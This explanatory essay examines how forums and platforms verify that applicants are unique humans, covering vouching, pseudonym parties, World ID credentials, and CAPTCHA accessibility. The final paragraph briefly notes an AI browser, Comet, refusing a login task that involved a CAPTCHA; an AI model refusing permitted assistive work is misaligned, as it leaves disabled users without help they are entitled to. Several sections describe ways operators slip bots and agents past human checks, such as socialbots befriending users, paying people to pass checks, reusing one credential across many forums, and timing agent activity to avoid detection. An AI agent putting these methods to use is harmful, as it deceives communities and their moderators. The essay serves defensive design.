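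The developer rosslazer has already built an index of this kind. The program, described in *Show HN*, collects public Vouch files and gives each person a score, with more weight for vouches from popular projects. The developer planned to let projects use the data to approve contributors automatically. The weighting makes it harder for an operator to raise its accounts' scores by creating empty projects to vouch for them. But Vouch files also list blocked people, so an unfair denunciation could follow someone from project to project.

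### What friends can't confirm

Programmers and privacy activists tried a more general form of vouching decades ago with PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages. A PGP user has a public key and a private key, which work like the pair in a passkey. If Alice wants to write to Charlie, she needs to know which public key is really his. Bob, whom she trusts, can confirm this by signing Charlie's key. People held key-signing parties to sign each other's keys in person.

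Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, points out that such a signature confirms only that Bob knows the key's owner as Charlie. "Charlie" might be a pseudonym, and the same person might have collected signatures for "Dave" at another party. The signature does support limited continuity, since later messages signed with the key come from whoever holds it, but the holder could be an agent to which Charlie has given the key. If Bob is wrong, Alice is the one harmed, because she trusts an impostor.

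Ford argues more generally that friends can confirm the presence of something but not its absence. For example, they can vouch that somebody plays the piano because they have heard it, but not that somebody has no other accounts, because people can easily keep those from their friends. Ford also thinks it is wrong to ask, since people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and many members of woof.group would presumably agree.

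Key-signing never became common, even among privacy activists, but researchers are still working on related ideas. ASML, a lab at Harvard, has demonstrated a digital wallet that lets people issue each other credentials confirming their relationship. Ford's objection would also apply to these credentials if a site used them to limit people to one account each.

### Counting everyone at once

Pseudonym parties avoid this problem because nobody has to vouch for anybody. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, argued that online misbehaviour usually results from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. A banned spammer can simply open another account. They proposed to make identities scarce by using the fact that each person has only one body. In Ford's later version, a medium-sized party works like this:

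1. People gather in an enclosed space, and the organisers close the entrances at a fixed time.
2. Everyone leaves one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each person's phone. The code becomes that person's token.
3. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone can compare its length with the number of people who were there.
4. The tokens expire at the next party.

Parties in different towns can close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two. Attendees don't show ID and can wear masks.

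A token is strong evidence of uniqueness and shows that a human was present at the party, but it doesn't show that the person is a member of the community. Because no individual vouches for the people admitted, the harm from a wrong admission falls on everyone who relies on the tokens. The organisers could also invent attendees or a whole event, perhaps with faked video. Ford proposes secretly sending witnesses from other towns to guard against this.

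Ford suggests that websites could accept tokens instead of CAPTCHAs. A bot can solve a new CAPTCHA every few seconds, whereas a person gets only one token per party. But under this design a site can't link a person's new token to their old one, so if parties were monthly, someone banned from a forum could return within a month.

An operator could also pay people to attend and hand over their tokens. Ford proposes a private booth that prints one real token and several fake ones, so that attendees can sell a fake and keep the real one. This could work for voting, where the buyer can't see which votes count. It would work less well for a forum, because the buyer could immediately see whether a token opened an account. To prevent this, the forum would have to accept the fake token and then hide the account's posts, as Reddit does with a shadowban.

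Meeting in person is hard to arrange. A noon deadline that suits one country falls at 3 a.m. in another, and some people can't travel or take time off work. A forum for radio restorers probably couldn't organise parties around the world for its own members, so somebody else would have to run them.

### Bots that made friends

Relationships are also easier to fake than they may seem. *The Socialbot Network*, a 2011 paper by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes how the researchers ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. They created the accounts by hand, and software sent the friend requests and posted random quotations as status updates.

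The bots first befriended each other so that they wouldn't look friendless. They then sent requests to 5,053 people chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. Next, they dropped many of their links to each other, because those links could have given them away, and sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. This time 54.6% accepted, including as many as 80% of those who had many friends in common with the bot. Cluley's press report, *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users*, gives the rate for friends of friends as 60%.

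Shared friends probably explain much of the increase, but perhaps not all of it, because the researchers did not assign shared friends at random. They also found that people with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger, and friends of friends tend to have more friends than average.

Facebook blocked only 20 of the bots, all after users had reported them as spam. Its engineers had assumed that fake accounts would lack trusted connections. Some software for detecting Sybil attacks is based on a similar assumption, and looks for clusters of accounts with few links to the rest of the network. Ford notes that an attacker can avoid this by connecting each fake account to real people instead of to other fakes. Such software may also reject real people with few connections.

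Facebook users risked almost nothing by accepting a friend request, so the study is better evidence about casual connections than about invitations that a member has to answer for. It does suggest that when one member carelessly lets a bot in, the next member is more likely to make the same mistake. The bots achieved this with random quotations, whereas a current agent could hold a conversation.

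### Renting real people

Idena shows what can happen when a check keeps bots out but their operators have money. It is a blockchain network (a shared record kept by its participants' computers) that aimed to give every person one account, one vote and an equal share of its rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022.

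Newcomers needed an invitation. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six puzzles within the same two minutes, choosing which arrangement of pictures formed a sensible story. Because everyone did this at once, one person could rarely keep more than two accounts. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, but newer AI models might solve the puzzles, according to the paper.

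Operators instead paid people to prove every few weeks that they were human. Ford had warned about this in November 2020, and the following month a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people who would take part for pay. Some operators changed the software to hide the private keys from the participants, so the operators controlled the accounts and did everything except the checks.

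Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work each time. That was more than the median wage in two of the countries where operators were hiring, which the researchers estimated at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

The researchers couldn't see the private agreements between operators and participants, some of whom may have willingly let an operator manage their accounts. The researchers based their conclusion on transaction records, admissions by two of the largest operators, and the lack of complaints from participants. Two of the three researchers owned Idena's tokens, which if anything gave them a reason to play down the problem.

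Idena's incentives also made careless invitations more likely. It rewarded members when their invitations led to new accounts, while each wrongly admitted account reduced everyone else's share of a fixed pot of rewards.

A hobby forum doesn't pay its members, so it would attract fewer operators of this kind. Hiring someone in Indonesia for half an hour at the median wage would cost 36 cents, about 70 times the half-cent value assumed earlier for a link-spam account. That would still be cheap for the person selling fake vintage parts, who could pay someone to join the forum or attend a pseudonym party, and then let an agent do the posting.

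Idena did find a way to limit the operators' political power. From March 2021, accounts could openly join a pool, which made them cheaper to run but gave the whole pool only one vote. This was the result in May 2022:

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a small "family" pool | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In a pool of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

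A forum with an invitation tree could borrow this idea by giving less weight to votes from accounts on the same branch. That would make it harder to promote a post with fake votes, but it wouldn't stop those accounts from posting.

### Making inviters more careful

One response to Idena's experience is to keep groups small. Family pools held steady at 12% to 15% of accounts while the large pools grew. Ohlhaver and colleagues think stronger ties made people in small pools more likely to hold each other accountable, but they did not investigate those pools in detail. A forum of several hundred people, however, can't rely on everyone knowing everyone else.

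But it can limit invitations. If every account could send one invitation a month, a single bad account could become 64 accounts in six months. A post quoted in *ActivityPub spam, onboarding* suggests giving each user one invitation, with moderators issuing more when they want the community to grow. If accepting and using an invitation took a month, the bad account could produce a chain of only seven accounts, including itself, in six months. The limit would also apply to genuine members.

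The post also proposes banning users whose invitees turn out to be spammers. Shared liability of this kind would raise the price of a bought invitation. If a member's account is worth *v* to them and the chance of losing it is *q*, they should want at least

*q* × *v*

to sell an invitation. Someone who valued their account at $100 and expected a 50% chance of a ban would want $50 or more. But an operator who already has a fake account on the forum doesn't value it in the same way, and would happily sacrifice it to bring in several others. To deter that operator, the moderators have to cut the whole branch, which may include real people who did nothing wrong.

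*brainstorming trust system ideas*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, proposes a gentler system. An inviter's reputation would suffer when their invitees behaved badly, and if the inviter was banned, the invitees would become uninvited users again, with limited posting rights. Real people among them would keep their accounts and could find someone else to vouch for them.

### People with nobody to vouch for them

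The most serious objection to vouching is that some people who belong in a community don't know anyone in it. In reply to the proposal for one invitation each, someone called it "bad in practice" and thought vulnerable people might suffer most. Kingsbury had the same worry about requiring woof.group applicants to meet a moderator, because closeted or isolated people may need the server most.

Shared liability makes this worse. A member might invite a friendly stranger if a mistake had no consequences, but probably not if they could lose their own account over it. The moderators may not notice how many people this keeps out, because people who can't get an invitation don't appear among the refused applications. Suppose 100 people would fit in well and only 30 of them know a member who would invite them. The false rejection rate is then at least 70%, even though the moderators haven't refused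 anybody.

A community can reduce the harm by offering a second way in. Under the Tildes proposal, people without an invitation could open an account, but could make only one post and five comments a day until someone vouched for them. This gives isolated people and agents alike a chance to become known, so the community would be relying on probation to screen these accounts. woof.group could similarly let members invite people they know and keep its approval queue for everyone else, so moderators would have fewer applications to read.

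Pseudonym parties would suit some closeted people better than invitations, because attendees don't have to tell anyone which communities they want to join. They could collect a token at a public event in their town and use it on woof.group, which couldn't link it to their accounts elsewhere. The moderators would still have to read their applications to judge whether they belonged there.

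## Personhood credentials and World ID

A pseudonym party limits each person to one token by requiring everyone to attend at the same time. The personhood credential that Adler and colleagues propose aims for the same limit without a gathering. An issuer checks each person once, and that person can then use the credential on any number of websites without revealing who they are.

The proposal doesn't specify how issuers should check people. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar. Other issuers might use biometrics or ask people to vouch for each other. The offline step that keeps AI agents from enrolling can have happened earlier, since a passport, for example, is evidence that its holder once completed the necessary steps in person.

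### Two requirements

Adler and colleagues require that credentials be limited to one per person and provide what they call unlinkable pseudonymity. An issuer enforces the limit by checking at enrolment that the applicant doesn't already have a credential. Expiry dates or regular re-authentication stop stolen and transferred credentials from working indefinitely. Unlinkable pseudonymity means that the issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and that two sites can't tell they share a user, even if they and the issuer compare records.

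The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a person qualifies with *m* issuers, and a site accepts all of them and allows *k* accounts per credential, that person can open

*m* × *k*

accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this on purpose. A single issuer for the whole world would limit deception most effectively, but it would also have a great deal of power and personal data. They prefer several issuers, so that people have a choice and nobody can collect more than a handful of credentials.

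### Counting people without identifying them

To meet both requirements, a site has to recognise a returning user without learning anything that would identify them elsewhere. The solution relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a friend who can't tell red from green doubts that the balls differ. The friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

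Worldcoin's *Zero-knowledge proofs*, a page of documentation for an early version of World ID, gives the example of proving that you are over 18 without revealing your age or date of birth. World ID is the largest attempt at a system of this kind. In simplified form, its early version worked like this:

1. The user's phone creates a long random number *s* and keeps it secret.
2. The phone computes a commitment, *C* = *H*(*s*), where *H* is a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse.
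3. After the issuer has checked the person, *C* goes on a public list of verified people.
4. To join a forum, the phone computes *N* = *H*(*s*, *a*), where *a* stands for that forum and the action of opening an account.
5. The phone sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret number whose commitment is on the list, and that *N* comes from the same number.
6. The forum checks the proof and looks for *N* in its records. If *N* is already there, this person has signed up before.

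The number *N* is called a nullifier. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* explains that the same person always produces the same nullifier for the same action, and a different one for any other action. The nullifier therefore works as a pseudonym for one site. A forum can keep the nullifier of someone it has banned and refuse that person next time. Another forum would receive a number that looks unrelated. The issuer can't trace the number either, because the proof doesn't reveal which commitment on the list it refers to.

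The current version gives sites less to track. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes single-use nullifiers. According to Docs.rs' *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0*, a nullifier still depends on an action, but the software generates a random action for session proofs. A forum can apparently still detect a second attempt to open an account without receiving a number that identifies the member on every later visit.

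These protections don't prevent other kinds of tracking. Adler and colleagues point out that sites can often recognise a person's browser, and a forum that also asks for an email address removes much of the privacy that the cryptography provides.

### The proposal's own list of risks

Adler and colleagues discuss risks in four areas: access, free expression, the power of issuers and sites, and attacks and errors.

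The risk to expression comes partly from what people believe. Someone who doesn't understand the mathematics may fear that a credential links their posts to their name, and say less. Readers may also dismiss what people without a credential write as the work of a bot. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents.

Issuers could choose which sites to support, and sites could choose which issuers to accept, for reasons that have little to do with users' interests. Some existing systems also have their own cryptocurrency, which complicates the relationship between an issuer and the people it enrols.

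An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Sites could trick users into uploading identity documents, supposedly to renew a credential, and users could steal or buy credentials from others. People who lose their phones need a way to replace a credential, but if replacement is too easy, one person can end up with several that work.

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people to study how personhood credentials should be designed. Participants were sceptical, partly because a new technology has unknown risks and they were used to the existing ways of proving who they are. Their willingness to use a credential depended on what data they would have to hand over and what the service was for. They thought credentials could make gaming and survey sites fairer, because one person with many accounts can take rewards from others.

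Participants whom Ide and Sharma asked to help design a system suggested periodic biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of issuers. The first two suggestions address the lending and theft of credentials, and are close to what Adler and colleagues require. Government supervision would not reassure everyone, especially the dissidents in the example above. Ide and Sharma's 23 interviews show what kinds of concerns people have, but are too few to estimate how common those concerns are.

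### The Orb

World ID belongs to a project called World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World's main developer, Tools for Humanity. Two of the 2024 proposal's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper acknowledges a Tools for Humanity employee's contributions, though it states that it doesn't endorse World ID.

To enrol fully, a person looks into an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their eyes and face. Software turns the iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

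Checking a newcomer against everyone already enrolled is much harder than unlocking a phone, which compares one face with one owner. A phone that accepts a stranger once in 10,000 tries is good enough. If World had the same error rate and 6 million users, each newcomer would match about 600 of them by chance, and the system would refuse nearly everybody as a duplicate. At an assumed rate of one false match per billion comparisons, it would still wrongly refuse 0.6% of newcomers with 6 million users and 63% with a billion. A worldwide system therefore needs an extremely distinctive physical feature, which helps explain why World scans irises.

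Adler and colleagues cite the project's announcement of 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Rival systems were much smaller. Proof of Humanity, which relies on vouching, had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. But even if World's figure had tripled since July 2024, only about one person in 450 worldwide would be enrolled. World's press release of April 2026, published by Business Wire, reports more than 450 million uses of World ID, which is not a count of people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported the same month that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up.

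### What World stores

World has changed how it stores iris codes several times. The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection* reports that World split the codes into encrypted pieces and deleted the older codes. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) describes a later version in which independent organisations hold the pieces, and neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation takes part.

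For example, three organisations can split the digit 7 so that none of them can read it alone. Two get random digits, say 4 and 9, and the third gets the digit that makes the total end in 7, which here is 4. Each digit looks random by itself. With suitable methods, the organisations can calculate with their pieces without putting them together. According to Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*, they have to determine whether the system has seen a code before. The arrangement protects people as long as the organisations don't pool their pieces.

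The photographs and a copy of the code go to the user's own phone, according to a chapter of the project's white paper reproduced by WorldDAO. The phone can also use the stored face image later to check that the person using the credential is the one who enrolled.

Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* criticised an earlier version of the system, arguing that an iris code is sensitive data in itself because it is unique to each person. It also cites a concern from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that a code might reveal somebody's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. Splitting the codes reduces the danger of a leak but doesn't fully answer the objection, since the system exists to recognise people it has scanned before.

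### Regulators' orders

Governments have repeatedly restricted the project, objecting to different parts of it. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that officials had accused it of collecting data in ways that broke local laws, and that some had later lifted their restrictions.

Several of the disputes concerned consent. World gave people its own cryptocurrency for signing up, and someone who badly needs the money may not be choosing freely. Brazil's data protection authority banned the payments in January 2025. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop for up to three months after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. The company accused the authority of going around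 the EU's procedures, but a court refused to suspend the order.

In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning because it collected face images it didn't need and kept data for too long. In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator, which was responsible for the EU case, ordered World to give people a proper way to delete their data. World appealed, arguing that its newer methods made the data anonymous.

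The Bavarian case shows a conflict between deleting biometric data and limiting each person to one credential. Someone who can erase every trace of their iris can enrol again and get a second credential, which would let them return to a forum that banned them. But if people can't erase everything, World keeps data derived from their bodies against their will. Adler and colleagues suggest a "right to be forgotten" for people who have lost trust in an issuer, though any issuer that allows it weakens its one-credential limit. An issuer could perhaps wait a year or two before deleting the data, so that nobody could use deletion to escape a ban quickly.

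### The services of October 2026

In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes three kinds of proof:

| Proof | How a person gets it | What it could tell a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Human | A scan at an Orb | This is a person who hasn't signed up here before |
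| Proof of Presence | A quick check by phone | Somebody was probably there |
| Proof of Attributes | A government document | The holder's age or nationality, for example |

Downloading the app is therefore not enough to prove uniqueness. If a forum accepted Proof of Presence because more people could get it, its check would work much like Reddit's passkeys and be just as weak against one person opening many accounts. None of the three proofs would show whether an applicant knows anything about old radios.

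The same month, World announced that the video-call service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting its system, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Verified participants in a Zoom call get a small blue badge after an app uses the phone's camera to compare them with their Orb record. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

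A company can send its staff to an Orb in the lobby and require the World ID badge for sensitive calls, but the volunteers who run a hobby forum can't do either. Reddit, which was considering World ID as one way to pass its human check, is in between because it has millions of users but no authority over them.

Some other uses only require counting people. *Prevent Double Human*, a blog post by the investor signumgc, describes a plan to reserve some concert tickets for verified people. A ticket seller who wants to stop one buyer from taking 500 tickets doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form, but a forum that wants human conversation does.

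### Lending a proof to an agent

World also offers AgentKit, software that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent. The agent can then show that a real and unique person stands behind it, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains. World later opened AgentKit to individuals, who can link a World ID to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*.

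The documentation of Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for agents, shows how a service can check such a proof:

1. The person registers a digital wallet, which links it to their World ID in a public register.
2. Before each browsing session, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key. The message names the page it wants to visit and expires quickly, so nobody can copy it and use it later.
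3. Browserbase checks the signature and looks up the wallet in the register.
4. If both are in order, the agent gets a "Verified" browser instead of a standard one.

EconoTimes reports that World argues for this because the number of agents, unlike the number of people, can grow without limit. A shop could limit each person to two concert tickets, however many agents they use to buy them. Adler and colleagues had proposed delegation for a similar reason. If an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, the site can suspend the owner's ability to verify agents. They also expected people to start distrusting unverified agents once honest owners had verified theirs.

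A forum that bans agents could refuse delegated proofs, just as it could refuse accounts with Reddit's "App" label. But this stops only operators who declare that they are using an agent. Someone who wants an agent to pass as a radio restorer would open the account as a person, using an ordinary proof, and then give the agent the password.

### Who is using the credential?

A valid proof shows that the holder of a secret number is on the list, but it doesn't always show that the enrolled person took part. An earlier edition of Worldcoin's documentation described several levels of assurance, and only the highest checked that the person using a World ID was its legitimate holder. At the level below, the proof showed only that somebody had once visited an Orb.

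A forum could require a face check at sign-up. This would make a stolen phone much less useful and a credential harder to sell outright, since the buyer's face wouldn't match. Letting people recover lost credentials also discourages theft and sale, because the original owner can take the credential back. Adler and colleagues argue that attackers gain little from a credential they will soon lose.

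These measures don't help if the holder cooperates, because the holder can pass the face check, open an account and sell that account rather than the credential. Such buyers already exist. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. They base their warnings about lending on cases like this and on CAPTCHA relays, but don't measure how many credentials change hands. The best measured case is Idena, where operators paid people to keep proving that they were human.

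Asking for a new proof every month would make the seller return to their phone 12 times a year. If each check took a minute, an operator who paid $2 an hour would spend about 40 cents a year per account. Keeping in touch with the seller would be a larger burden, but Idena's operators managed to do that every one to three weeks.

The handover is also hard to detect afterwards. Adler and colleagues discuss a dating site that bans agents from verified accounts, and concede that the site may struggle to detect users who break the rule after signing up. They suggest looking for signs such as an account that is active at all hours, but an operator could avoid this sign by keeping the agent inactive for part of each day.

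### One person, a thousand forums

A site that allows only one account per credential can still limit bulk accounts when people sell access to their credentials. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts on a large platform with this rule has to find 1,000 sellers. If each charged $20, an assumed price, the accounts would cost $20,000, compared with less than $100 for the new Reddit accounts described earlier.

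The calculation is different for an operator who wants one account on each of 1,000 small forums. Each forum counts its own nullifiers, so one credential is new to every forum and can open all 1,000 accounts. The operator pays one person $20, or two cents per account. A ten-second face check at every forum would take that person less than three hours in total, adding about half a cent per account at $2 an hour. A link-spammer whose accounts are worth half a cent each would still lose money, but the price is no higher than that of a difficult CAPTCHA.

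Unlinkability makes this worse. If one forum bans the account, the other 999 can't use its nullifier to recognize the same credential. The issuer doesn't know where people use their credentials either, so it wouldn't notice somebody joining 1,000 forums in an afternoon.

In principle, a group of forums could agree to use the same value of *a* when they ask for a proof. Each person would then have the same nullifier on every forum, and a ban on one could apply to all of them. But the forums could also see which members they had in common. Ten forums about old radios might accept that, but the members of woof.group would probably not want their accounts there linked to their accounts on a forum where they discuss their jobs.

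### Adding a credential to local admission

A small forum may benefit most from a credential by using it to count each person's applications rather than their accounts. An operator can otherwise apply repeatedly, using a new email address to look like a new applicant each time. If each application has a 10% chance of success, 20 applications will probably get at least one account in. If the forum requires a proof with every application and records the nullifier before anyone reads the text, the operator would need 20 people's credentials to make those 20 attempts.

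The forum for radio restorers could run admission like this:

1. The applicant proves that they hold a credential that nobody has used to apply before.
2. They answer the forum's question about a radio they have worked on.
3. A moderator decides whether they seem to belong.
4. An accepted newcomer starts with limited posting rights.
5. If the forum bans someone, it keeps the nullifier and refuses further applications from it.

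The credential would reduce the number of applications the moderator has to judge, but wouldn't make the moderator better at spotting bots. In the earlier example, a moderator who caught 80% of bots admitted 200 when 1,000 applied. If the operator could borrow only five credentials, the same moderator would receive five bot applications and admit one. This could help a forum under attack a lot, but it would barely help one that gets five bot applications a month.

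The forum would also have to be more careful about mistakes. Someone AskHistorians wrongly banned as a bot could still open another account, against the rules. A credential would prevent that, so a wrong decision would last as long as the forum kept the record. Applicants would need a way to appeal, and perhaps a second attempt after a few months.

Most genuine applicants won't have visited an Orb, so requiring a credential would turn them away. If the credential is optional, bots will apply without one. The forum could still read applications that include a proof before the others. Suppose 30 of 100 genuine applicants had a proof on a day when 1,000 bots applied without one. The 30 would get a quick answer, and the other 70 would wait among the bots unless a member vouched for them. *Inside World ID*, a page by Dock, which sells identity products, suggests that communities may need proof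 that someone is human but not that they are unique. This design needs proof of uniqueness more than proof of humanness, because most of the benefit comes from limiting how many applications each person can submit.

### Depending on an issuer

A forum that relies on World ID depends on an outside organisation's money, prices and legal position, whereas it could change a question it wrote itself in a minute. Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, cut staff in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). The following month, Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the project had raised new funding by selling its cryptocurrency.

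World also plans to charge businesses for each user they verify, a fee that signumgc describes as announced but not yet activated. The fee may never apply to hobby forums. If it did, even ten cents per applicant would cost a forum $100 on a day with 1,000 applications, although requiring a proof should keep applications far below that number.

Regulators' decisions could also affect a forum. If a country stopped Orb scans, restorers there who hadn't enrolled could no longer get a credential. And if an issuer secretly created false credentials, the moderators couldn't detect them, because the proofs would be valid.

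Axios reports that World has published its protocol so that any app can use it, which should make it harder for the company to shut out a forum it dislikes. Publishing it doesn't let anyone else enrol people with an Orb, though. A forum could protect itself better by accepting credentials from several issuers, such as World, a government and the organisers of pseudonym parties. A person who qualified with all three could then apply three times, but a small forum could probably tolerate that.

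It would also help to keep the forum's own accounts separate from the credential and use proofs only for applications and bans. If the issuer closed, existing members could still log in with their passwords, but the forum would lose its defence against repeat applicants, and the moderators would have to go back to reading every application.

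## What the checks cost disabled people, newcomers and privacy

A false rejection rate is an average, so it can be low even if one group of people fails almost every time. If a forum asks newcomers to type the number in a picture and 2% of genuine applicants fail, most of that 2% may be blind. People who pass a check also spend time on it, and often have to give up personal information.

### A rule about logging in

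The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, restricts the use of "cognitive function tests" at login in criterion 3.3.8 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines such a test as a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Examples include remembering a password for a particular site, spelling a word correctly, doing a sum, solving a puzzle and copying distorted letters. Giving one's own name, email address or phone number doesn't count, because these are the same on every website.

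A login step may require a cognitive function test only if at least one of these is true:

- the site offers another way to log in that doesn't involve such a test;
- something helps the user complete the test, such as a password manager or the ability to copy and paste;
- the test is to recognise objects, such as the cars in a grid of photos;
- the test is to identify a picture, or other content that isn't text, that the user gave the site earlier.

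W3C advises sites not to rely on the last two exceptions, because some people with cognitive disabilities can't do those tests either. A stricter criterion, explained in W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*, removes both.

W3C states that Criterion 3.3.8 "does not cover creation of a username or initiation of an account", because the criterion is meant to reduce a burden that people face every time they return. A forum can ask newcomers a very hard question without violating this criterion, though the rest of WCAG still applies to the form. The criterion does cover account recovery, so a site that used secret questions, which many of Google's users couldn't answer, would also have to offer another method. It also covers tests that appear only when a login looks suspicious. A passkey is acceptable because the user can choose how to unlock the device.

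The definition is still useful for judging entry checks that the rule doesn't cover. A question about which part of a radio usually fails first tests memory, so a forum that asked it at every login would need to offer an alternative, such as an emailed link. The Arch forum's command relies less on memory, since an applicant with a Linux computer can copy the command and paste the answer.

Picking out the cars in a grid falls under the exception for recognising objects. Puzzles that require more than recognition do not, such as turning a model of a walrus to face the way a hand is pointing or multiplying the number of cats by the number of dogs. Many of the newer CAPTCHA puzzles rely on counting, rotating or keeping track of things, so a site that used them at login would have to offer another way in.

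A written application is harder to classify. It doesn't require recalling a set answer, but composing a paragraph arguably involves manipulating information, and W3C doesn't discuss the case. W3C does list correct spelling as a cognitive function test, so a moderator who refused people for bad spelling would be setting one. An applicant with dyslexia might use a chatbot to fix the spelling, and the moderator might then refuse the application because it sounded like AI.

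### CAPTCHAs without sight or hearing

W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a separate working group draft, covers registration as well as login. Its main objection is that a CAPTCHA uses one human ability as proof of being human, and so excludes people who don't have it.

Blind people usually use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a page or sends it to a braille display. Screen readers can't read pictures, so websites normally attach a written description. For a CAPTCHA, the description would give away the answer. Under WCAG, the site may therefore describe only what the picture is for, if it also offers a version that uses another sense. The wiki question about the number on a locomotive has the same problem, because a description that helped a blind applicant would also help a bot.

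The usual alternative to a picture test is a recording of distorted speech over background noise. A sighted person can look at a picture until it makes sense, but someone who misses a word in a recording has to replay it and may get a new recording instead. Deafblind people can't use either version.

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) includes figures from an earlier study of 162 people. The average time was 9.9 seconds for distorted text and 50.9 seconds for blind users. Participants solved 80% of the text puzzles and 39–43% of the audio ones. If a site allows three independent attempts, someone with an 80% chance of passing each one has less than a 1% chance of failing all three, while someone with a 43% chance of passing each one has a 19% chance of failing all three.

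People with some sight also do worse. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a check that uses thermal images, tested Google's reCAPTCHA for comparison. People with normal sight succeeded on 82.5% of their attempts, and people with poor sight on 70.6% with their glasses and 48.4% without them. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the paper's purpose was to show that its own system was easier and the normal-sighted group had only 30 people.

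CAPTCHAs slow everyone else down too. In the 2023 study, average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type. Google's image puzzles took 18 seconds, or 22 when they were part of a more natural task. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) reports a survey in which half of users needed at least two attempts, and Ide and Sharma report that 48.5% succeeded on the first try.

Accessible versions can also let bots in. W3C cites a study in which Google's own speech recognition solved Google's audio CAPTCHA 90% of the time. Google later began refusing to play the audio to some visitors, telling them that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. This may have stopped some bots, but it also locked out blind people who depended on the audio.

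Checks that run in the background are more accessible because the visitor has nothing to solve, but they can still go wrong for disabled people. W3C reports that visitors who navigated by keyboard, as many screen reader users do, no longer passed reCAPTCHA's checkbox and got an image puzzle instead.

Forum questions are fairly accessible by comparison. A screen reader can read a question about radios as easily as any other text, so a blind radio restorer should find it much easier than a CAPTCHA. It may exclude people with language, learning or cognitive disabilities. W3C recommends accepting answers in different forms and letting people ask for a different kind of puzzle. This conflicts with De Dauw's advice to wiki administrators to use a single question.

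### When the agent is an aid

Some blind people use AI agents because many programs are designed for users who can see the screen and point at things. They can describe what they want, and the agent finds the right buttons. *Morae* (2025) describes a one-week study in which two totally blind people and two legally blind people used an agent for everyday web tasks.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested how much an agent could help blind people use desktop programs such as Word. Eight participants used the agent for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them and part of another 34%. It was good at simple steps such as changing a font, but often failed to find settings hidden in menus. Newer models would probably do better. Some participants kept passwords and banking away from the agent. They also wanted more than automation,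 such as help understanding unfamiliar screens and recovering from errors.

Suppose a blind radio restorer asks an agent to fill in a forum's registration form. The restorer is present, belongs in the community, has one account and intends to write their own posts, so all four claims from the beginning hold. But the forum's software is interacting with an agent, and a check on mouse movements would probably block it. The agent might also refuse the task, as the AI browser Comet did when it encountered a login form protected by a CAPTCHA.

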